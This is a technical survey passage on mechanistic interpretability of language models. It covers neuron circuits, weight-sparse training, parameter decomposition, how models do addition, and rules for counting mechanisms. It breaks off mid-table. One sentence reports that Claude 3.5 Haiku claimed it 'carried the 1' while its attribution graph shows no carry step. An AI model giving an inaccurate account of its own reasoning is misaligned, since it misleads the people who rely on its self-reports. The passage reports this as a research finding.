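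### Why a zero residual is not enough

Using neurons as units leaves no residual, but neither does the full list of a network's parameters, which nobody would call an explanation. The computation that a dictionary would have put in an error node is spread over neurons that somebody still has to describe and connect.

The connections are the harder part. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence. They had to keep about 100,000 of these to get above 80% faithfulness. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them. RelP also freezes attention patterns, so, like attribution graphs, it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

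Some connections between features may also have no function in the network. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even perfect features have to pass information through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them separate. Two features that are never active together can therefore have a large weight between them, which suggests a relationship that the network doesn't use. Researchers call these interference weights.

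This helps make sense of the reaction to Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate of 90%. Cammarata is estimating the share of units that have a job someone could summarise, whereas Hilton is talking about how much of the whole computation anyone has understood.

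### Training networks with fewer connections

If the connections make a network hard to explain, one option is to train a network with few of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the network is less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

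To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, which use nearly all their weights) that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly hurt performance on the task.

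The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections serve something other than this task.

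Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence that a circuit has been understood than a low loss on the original task.

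Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. In a forum post distinguishing activation, circuit, and weight sparsity, Leo Gao describes the method as a simple way to rule out interference weights, at a "terrible cost". Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it less capable. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives the same limit. The OpenAI researchers don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

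They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other quotation mark. Such edits worked for two simple tasks in a four-layer model. A compromise that takes less compute is to sparsify only part of an existing model, as Draye and colleagues did with attention, but they caution that the resulting circuits are not complete explanations.

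### Whether the small circuits are real

A search for the smallest circuit that does a task may find one that the model doesn't use. Jacob Drori tested this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, with sparse models trained on simple stories. The finding of smaller circuits mostly replicated. But Drori also made up a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and pruning produced a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

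In another test, two people appear in a sentence and the model must choose "him" or "her" for the first. Drori pruned the model on sentences in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits apparently did this. They almost always failed when both people had the same gender, while the original model chose correctly 81% of the time.

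Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful than if he had set them to averages, as Gao and colleagues did. The result counts against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition says that a search in a large network can delete several important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, and so get almost any output from the few remaining nodes. The commenter suspects that recent neuron circuits have the same problem but hadn't checked. The circuits of Arora and colleagues should be less likely to have it, because they rank neurons by score instead of searching for a combination that gives the right output.

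In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test individual weights without choosing a task. They delete one weight from an MLP layer, find where in a large text the predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, and separately only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 8 of those units, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else removes 1, the "inverse" is 0.1. The score is the lower of recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

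| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models have a reliable short rule. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no such rule. About 99% of that model's weights are zero and need no explanation, so someone could also report that over 99% of its parameters are understood. A reliable rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

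### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to get simple parts out of an ordinary dense network after training. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_c P_c$$

The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025, which uses gradients to estimate which components matter. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues published later that year, tests this by random deletion. It learns an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, and runs the network with the weights

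$$W'(x)=\sum_c\Big[g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c\Big]P_c$$

Training penalises both changes in the output and the total importance. A component with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 gets a random strength, so the output stays the same only if that component doesn't matter on that input. Random strengths also make it hard for errors to cancel, which is what spoiled the pruned circuits. According to the comment on Drori's post, the developers later went further and let an adversary choose the deletions.

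Both 2025 methods were first applied to toy networks. Their successors have since been applied to language models, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that one of them, VPD, found fewer working components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that holds in larger models, the decomposition would at least not have more parts than the layers have neurons. It's too early to rely on this. The same commenter reports unfaithful circuits when pruning graphs built from these components, and in July 2026 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote that the field had yet to identify an interpretable basis for the weights of dense models. They also ask whether a learned decomposition reflects the network's computation or just the objective used to train the decomposition, a doubt that also applies to sparse dictionaries.

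### What each option leaves unexplained

| Option | Main advantage | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own neurons | Works on existing large models, with no MLP reconstruction error | Weak activations, most connections between neurons, and why attention heads attend where they do |
| Weight-sparse training | Few connections, and circuits small enough to check by hand | Most individual weights, and any dense model without a reliable bridge |
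| Parameter decomposition | Applies to dense networks and tests components by deleting them | What the components do and how they interact, and whether the method works on frontier models |

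## Arithmetic as a worked case of many small heuristics

Adding two small numbers is one of the simplest things a language model does, and researchers have analysed how models do it using neurons, curves fitted to activations, and transcoder latents. This makes it a good test of whether a skill comes from one general mechanism or many special ones. The evidence suggests that models use something between a single procedure that works for any pair of numbers, like the column addition that children learn, and a separately memorised answer for each pair.

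Most of this work concerns a single forward pass, one run through the model's layers that produces one token. These models treat a number such as 226 as one token, so they must produce the whole answer in one pass.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), none of which had extra training on arithmetic. Their prompts had four tokens, such as "226−68=", and used numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations. Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions right, but GPT-J got only 23%. For each operation, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, all of which the model had answered correctly.

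"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find the circuit for arithmetic. While the model ran on one prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP layer or attention head with its output on another prompt, such as "21+17=", and measured how much probability moved from the first prompt's answer to the second's. In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer mattered at the positions of the two numbers and the operator. A few attention heads then copied information about these three tokens to the "=" sign, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. Addition needed six heads and multiplication needed 20.

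With everything outside the circuit set to its average value, faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. This measure compares the correct answer's output score with the highest output score, so 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit solved 96% of the problems.

In each of the 16 later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough for high faithfulness. That makes about 3,200 neurons per operation. For a typical pair of operations, the intersection of the two sets was 54% of their union, so about 70% of the neurons that mattered for one operation also mattered for the other.

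When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers, they saw recognisable patterns. For "226−68=", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because the answer ends in 8. Both directly raise the scores of answers that fit. A third responds to the second number alone and passes information to later layers. None of these neurons singles out 158, but their effects add up, and 158 gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They sorted the neurons into five types:

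| Type | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the answer has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) |

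An algorithm labeled the neurons. For each neuron and rule, it made two lists of equal length, one of the problems that fit the rule and one of the problems on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, it also considered how much they promoted the correct one. If the lists shared at least 60% of their problems, the neuron got that rule as a label. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons got at least one.

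The 91% is a share of neurons and does not measure accuracy. The threshold is also easier to meet for broad rules. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would still share about 50% of its list with it, compared with 10% for a rule about a specific last digit.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the labels matter. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero. For addition, accuracy fell to 56% on average for problems that fit the heuristic and to 86% for problems that didn't. The gap was smaller for multiplication, at 80% and 89%. The model still solved many problems because other heuristics promoted the right answer, and because some neurons were inactive on problems that fit their heuristic. In the second, the researchers took a problem, identified the heuristics that should apply to it, and removed the neurons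 that best matched them. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated labels.

So the labels pick out neurons that matter for particular problems. It is less clear whether the labels are precise enough to compute sums from, since neither experiment replaced a neuron's activation with the one its label predicts.

The heuristics also help explain wrong answers. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total.

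To see how the heuristics arise, Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest version with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each point, the neurons that would remain at the end accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced, though one could have existed before step 23,000.

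### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) started from how models represent numbers. It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With these smaller numbers and a short instruction in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% right.

In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, they found one component that grows steadily with the number and others that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

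$$\mathbf{h}_a=C\,\mathbf{B}(a)^\top,\qquad \mathbf{B}(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]$$

A cosine and a sine with the same period trace a circle. Adding the steadily growing component stretches the circle into a helix. This model has four circles that share this one component, so it describes each number with nine values, which the fitted matrix $C$ maps to activation space.

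To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's version of $a$, and measured how much the score for $a+b$ rose. The helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the nine directions of highest variance, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the directions of highest variance, so the model's representation of numbers probably has other structure too.

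If a number is an angle on a dial, adding a second number means turning the dial further. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add in this way, which researchers call the "clock" algorithm after earlier work on small networks. The formula for combining the angles is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

with $\alpha=2\pi a/T$ and $\beta=2\pi b/T$, and a similar one for the sine. Take 36 + 59. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where the 5 is. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95.

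The second dial alone would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° for neighbouring digits on the first dial. Using both dials lets the model tolerate larger errors in each. The straight component is even less reliable. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along a line that fitted GPT-J's activations almost perfectly ($R^2=0.997$), they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%.

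In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into output scores. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to solve 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of linear and periodic terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When the fitted values replaced the real ones, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. The heuristic labels haven't been tested by this kind of replacement. However, each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers.

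Kantamneni and Tegmark's account lacks a central step. The formula for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ multiplies terms that depend on $a$ by terms that depend on $b$, and they couldn't find where the model does this multiplication. The helix for $a+b$ also worked less well in Llama3.1-8B. They suspect that this model partly uses other methods, perhaps because it has a different type of MLP layer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

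*Circuit Tracing* presents an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find out what each latent in the graph does, the paper runs Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99. It then shows how active the latent is at the "=" sign for every pair of numbers in an "operand plot", a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A diagonal stripe means that the latent depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots means that it depends on the last digits. Since the plot covers every problem, it completely describes the latent's activity on this task.

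Haiku works on the last digit and on the approximate size of the answer in parallel:

1. For the last digit, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" latent, which the researchers label _6 + _9. The underscore stands for any other digits. This latent in turn activates latents for sums that end in 5.
2. For the size, low-precision latents activate another lookup-table latent, for adding something near 36 to something near 60. It activates a latent for sums near 92.
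3. The two paths then combine. Among the numbers that end in 5, only 95 is within 5 of 92. Latents for sums ending in 95 become active, and the model outputs 95.

In column addition, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down 5 and carry 1 to the tens. Haiku's graph has no separate step for carrying. The rough estimate already includes the extra ten, because the low-precision path starts from the approximate size of each full number, not from its tens digit. The method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95, and it replied that it had carried the 1. The graph for the answer 95 contained the same kinds of latents as before.

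Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the same estimate of the sum's size. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

Why does the model need lookup tables at all? Before its threshold applies, a latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, $f(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)+c$. It follows that

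$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

A latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs. The clock formula has the same problem, because a product of two terms isn't a sum of separate contributions. The lookup-table latents are thus at the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. However, these latents come from a different model, and they show how the transcoder performs the step, which may not be how Haiku does.

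The researchers also looked at the weights between latents, which are the same for every prompt. Latents for sums ending in 5, for example, receive input from the latents for both _6 + _9 and _7 + _8. The researchers call this a "graph of heuristics", in which simple heuristics about the inputs feed more precise ones about the answer. Almost no latent represents the full answer until the last few layers.

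### Whether the accounts conflict

These accounts mostly seem to describe the same kind of computation at different levels. A hypothetical neuron that takes $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$ as input, where $s$ is the sum, and activates when this exceeds 0.9 would be active exactly when the sum ends in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit pattern. With a period of 100 and a centre of 95, such a neuron would be active for sums from 88 to 102, which looks like a range heuristic. The Anthropic researchers also describe their latents as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method.

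GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%, so the last digit was usually right. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that failure to carry was not the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model goes wrong when it converts the helix into an answer.

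Researchers still disagree about whether periodic structure fully explains the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues consider it only part of a more complex mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* reports important latents that have no simple period, such as one for numbers starting with 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method among several. The two studies also rest on different models. The detailed evidence for heuristics comes mostly from Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model in which the helix worked least well. The evidence for the clock comes mostly from GPT-J, which got most of the additions wrong in the heuristics study.

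One way to test whether the later neurons all read one shared code would be to shift only the helix for $a+b$ in the middle of the model and measure how those neurons respond. If they do share a code, the neurons that track the last digit and those that track a range should shift to the new sum together. If many of them don't change, those neurons must be getting their information from somewhere else.

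### Shortcuts in longer multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, studied harder problems but examined only the models' answers, not their internal computation. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, with each digit as its own token. The models quickly learned to get the first and last digits of the product right over 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits could be as low as 10%, no better than guessing.

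They explain this by shortcuts that use only a few input digits to predict one output digit. To score a shortcut, they set all the other input digits to zero, multiply, and check how often the output digit is still correct. In 27 × 38, the last digit follows from 7 × 8 alone, and this shortcut never fails. The leading digits narrow down the first digit of the answer but don't determine it. With only its leading digits, 93 × 47 becomes 90 × 40, which is 3,600, but the correct answer is 4,371. A middle digit depends on many products and carries, so no short rule predicts it well. The models learned the digits with good shortcuts first.

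Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn shortcuts of increasing complexity instead of an algorithm. The accuracy pattern alone is weak evidence for this, because a network that had imperfectly learned the standard algorithm would probably also make most mistakes in the middle, where the most carries occur. A second experiment is more suggestive. When the researchers changed the rule so that the "correct" answer was two, four or eight times the real product, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of its level on ordinary multiplication. The models seem to have learned whatever mapping the examples contained, and the usual meaning of the symbols seems to have helped them little.

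Accuracy rose from 73% when the models answered directly to 98% when they learned to write out eight steps of Egyptian multiplication, a method based on repeated doubling. Each written token comes from a new forward pass that can use the earlier tokens as input, so a model can do a hard calculation as a series of easy steps. For the same reason, the mathematical strength of current models doesn't show how a single forward pass adds. Much of that strength appears in written-out reasoning, and a model that reasons well in writing could still rely on lookup tables for each small sum.

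### How many parts a trivial skill takes

| Study | Model | Units | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 3,200 neurons per operation | The 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 layers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 neurons | Enough to solve 80% of the addition prompts |
| *Circuit Tracing* | 18-layer model | 2,931 latents | Prominent on two-digit addition |

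These totals are surprisingly similar, but each depends on a cut-off, so they aren't independent estimates of one true number. They still suggest that adding small numbers involves thousands of units, even though column addition needs only a table of 100 digit pairs and a rule for carrying.

The number of components is much smaller when each one is a larger unit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a circuit of ten components for sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Three of the ten are whole MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons, and the researchers still had to work out by hand what each component does.

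Some of the thousands of units are also used outside addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the _6 + _9 latent active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the _6 + _9 latent with one for _9 + _9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998. A heuristic that applies only to particular digits can therefore be useful in many kinds of text, and a full explanation of two-digit addition would also explain a small part of how Haiku predicts dates.

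Even for a skill as simple as addition, *Circuit Tracing* reports "numerous mistakes" in labels based only on examples of text that activated a latent, though it gives no error rate. The researchers had labelled one _6 + _9 latent as representing any sum ending in 5. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary text because a number ending in 5 tends to follow in both cases. But the two labels predict activation on quite different sets of inputs, since ten of the 100 possible pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and only two of those ten consist of a 6 and a 9. The researchers also confused low-precision latents of different widths, and they couldn't always tell whether a latent responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the text.

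The researchers found these errors because they could test every two-digit problem. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar errors in labels for refusal latents would be much harder to notice. The researchers suspect that labels such as "harmful request" group together latents with different roles.

### Why arithmetic may not be typical

Addition might involve more heuristics than other skills. The usual algorithm works on separate digits, but these models receive up to three digits in one token and must produce the answer in one pass. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with a token for each digit might work differently. Copying a name from earlier in a text may need far fewer special cases than addition.

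Addition could also be unusually tidy. It has exact answers and a regular structure that researchers already understood, so they knew to look for last digits and ranges. Researchers have no such guide for many language skills, whose heuristics could be more numerous and harder to recognise. There is some evidence of heuristics outside arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a small model trained on the board game Othello used many heuristics to predict legal moves.

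Nikankin and colleagues also found the heuristics in a larger model, Llama3-70B, where removing them had a clearer effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) investigates whether the same neurons handle a calculation in symbols, words and code, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) investigates whether arithmetic has its own circuits. If arithmetic turns out to be largely separate from language, counts of its heuristics will be a poor guide to how many mechanisms the rest of a model contains.

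## Deciding whether two circuits are one mechanism or two

A count of mechanisms means little without a rule for when two pieces of computation are the same. Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation, but nobody would call these 3,200 mechanisms. Counting types of heuristic gives five, while someone who thinks the neurons all read one shared code might count only one.

### Four rules applied to one example

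Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test task in which the model must work out who receives something. GPT-2 small should complete "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with the second name, "Kelly". It should complete "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" with the first name, "Justin".

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each such prompt. For every attention head involved, they split the outputs of earlier components along the directions the head reads. They then removed the most important pieces, which they call signals, until the head no longer attended to the word in question. When they grouped the circuits by shared signals, GPT-2's fell into two clean clusters, one for each name order.

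In both clusters, the same head in layer 9 copies the answer to the output, but it receives different signals in each. If the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head responds to that mark. If the answer is the first name, the copying head responds to vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that clearly fitted better than chance, so the clusters are firmer evidence than the descriptions.

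One rule is that two computations are the same mechanism if they use the same components. The result depends on what we treat as a component. Both name orders use the same copying head, which suggests one mechanism if the components are heads, but there are two mechanisms if the components are signals.

Under another rule, two circuits count as one mechanism if one computation can stand in for the other under intervention. Franco and colleagues didn't swap the signals between name orders, so we can't apply this rule yet. The signals reaching the copying head in the two orders point in partly opposite directions, so it's doubtful that a swap would work.

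A more lenient rule counts two computations as one if they carry out the same abstract algorithm. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe the IOI algorithm as finding all the names, removing duplicates and outputting what is left. The computations for both name orders fit this description, but so would almost any network that does the task correctly. The rule also may not pick out a single algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe work in which Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation for toy networks small enough to allow it, and often found that several algorithms fitted the same network.

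The last rule is to write the shortest description that covers both computations and count its parts. Wu and colleagues argue similarly that a model with a separate algorithm for each phrasing has compressed its task badly. Suppose that the copying step takes 10 lines to describe and each way of marking the answer takes 6. Two separate descriptions take 32 lines in total, while a joint description that includes the copying step once takes 22 and has three parts. The two ways of marking would become one part only if a single rule of fewer than 12 lines covered both. Parameter decomposition automates something similar by looking for a few simple components. But nobody can prove in general that a description is the shortest, so someone may find a shorter one that changes the count.

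| Rule | Mechanisms for the two name orders in GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Same components (copying head) | 1 |
| Same components (signals) | 2 |
| Same function under intervention | 1 if the signals can be swapped, otherwise 2 (untested) |
| Same abstract algorithm | 1 |
| Shortest joint description | 3, with the invented line counts |

The intervention rule is probably the most useful for judging a claim of understanding, because its predictions can fail. Under any rule, the answer for one model may not hold for another. Pythia-160M's circuits for the same prompts form a larger number of small clusters, which follow sentence wording more than the order of the names.

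### How dictionaries inflate the count

If the units are latents, the count also depends on the dictionary. Anthropic researchers chose twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a transcoder latent that was active on all of them, as a latent for "say 'during'" should be. Every latent they found was active on only some of the prompts, and latents from larger transcoders tended to be more specialised. Haiku may have several routes to "during", but a dictionary can also split a feature that the network treats as one.

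Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that used points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was known to be two. Yet 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better than the best possible pair on the usual objective, which rewards low error and few active latents. This held for every sparsity penalty Makelov and colleagues tried up to a weight of about 7. More data wouldn't help, because the comparison already assumes unlimited data. Makelov and colleagues also found that a dictionary for GPT-2 small spread a yes-or-no fact about position in the IOI task over at least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues know of no study that tests whether these latents have different functions.

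Absorption is a related problem, in which a general latent stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues derived it for two features, one of which occurs only together with the other. Let feature 1 be "begins with S" and feature 2 be "is the word *short*", with directions $\mathbf{y}_1$ and $\mathbf{y}_2$ of length one at right angles. The activation $\mathbf{x}$ is $\mathbf{y}_1$ for other S words (probability $p_{10}$), $\mathbf{y}_1+\mathbf{y}_2$ for "short" (probability $p_{11}$), and zero otherwise. Now take two latents that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

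$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{y}_1-\delta\mathbf{y}_2)\cdot\mathbf{x}\big),\qquad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{y}_2\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=a_1\mathbf{y}_1+a_2(\mathbf{y}_2+\delta\mathbf{y}_1)$$

For other S words, $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$, so the reconstruction is exact. For "short", $a_1=1-\delta$ and $a_2=1$, which gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=(1-\delta)\mathbf{y}_1+\mathbf{y}_2+\delta\mathbf{y}_1=\mathbf{y}_1+\mathbf{y}_2$$

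This is exact too, whatever $\delta$ is. But the sparsity penalty is proportional to the expected total activity,

$$\mathbb{E}[a_1+a_2]=p_{10}+p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

which is lowest at $\delta=1$. At that point the general latent means "begins with S, unless the word is *short*", and the latent for "short" also carries the information about its first letter. This version lets the second decoder column grow longer than one. If training keeps every column at length one, total activity on "short" falls from 2 to $\sqrt2$ instead of to 1, so absorption still reduces the loss. The derivation shows that training can favour absorption, but not that every dictionary will end up with it.

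Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Setting the latent for "short" to zero lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6, while every other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Average absorption rates reached about 35% in some dictionaries and rose with width and sparsity, although these rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first-letter spelling. Anyone reading such a dictionary one latent at a time would see a rule with strange exceptions and a separate special case for each exception, which looks like a long tail of heuristics even if the network uses one general feature.

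Latents may not be the smallest units, either. Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second dictionary had only 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. If these smaller pieces are the real units, the number of units drops by a factor of 21. But the second dictionary was trained only on the directions, and nobody tested whether GPT-2 uses the pieces separately. Leask and colleagues also moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding the latents that were unlike any in the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by about 10%, so it had missed some information altogether.

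Another test is to retrain the same dictionary from a different random seed. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a second run (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Shi and colleagues report that, in work by Gerasimov and colleagues, the stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. As a group, however, the unstable latents lay in subspaces that reappeared across runs, so the information seems to be real while the individual directions are partly arbitrary. If so, the number of unstable latents would not be a reliable count of mechanisms.

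Stability also depends on training. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, end-to-end SAEs learned different latents from different seeds unless training also rewarded them for matching later activations. Agreement between runs can be misleading, though, as one kind of dictionary looked stable because every run began from the same starting point.

### How averaging merges circuits

Dictionaries can also undercount. A dictionary with too few latents can lower its error by merging features that tend to occur together. Circuit searches have a similar weakness. They usually score each connection on many examples, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. This procedure always returns one circuit, even if the examples use different mechanisms.

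Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists several objects with the box that holds each one, and the model has to name the object in a given box. They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness (1 for a perfect circuit, 0 for an empty one):

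| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
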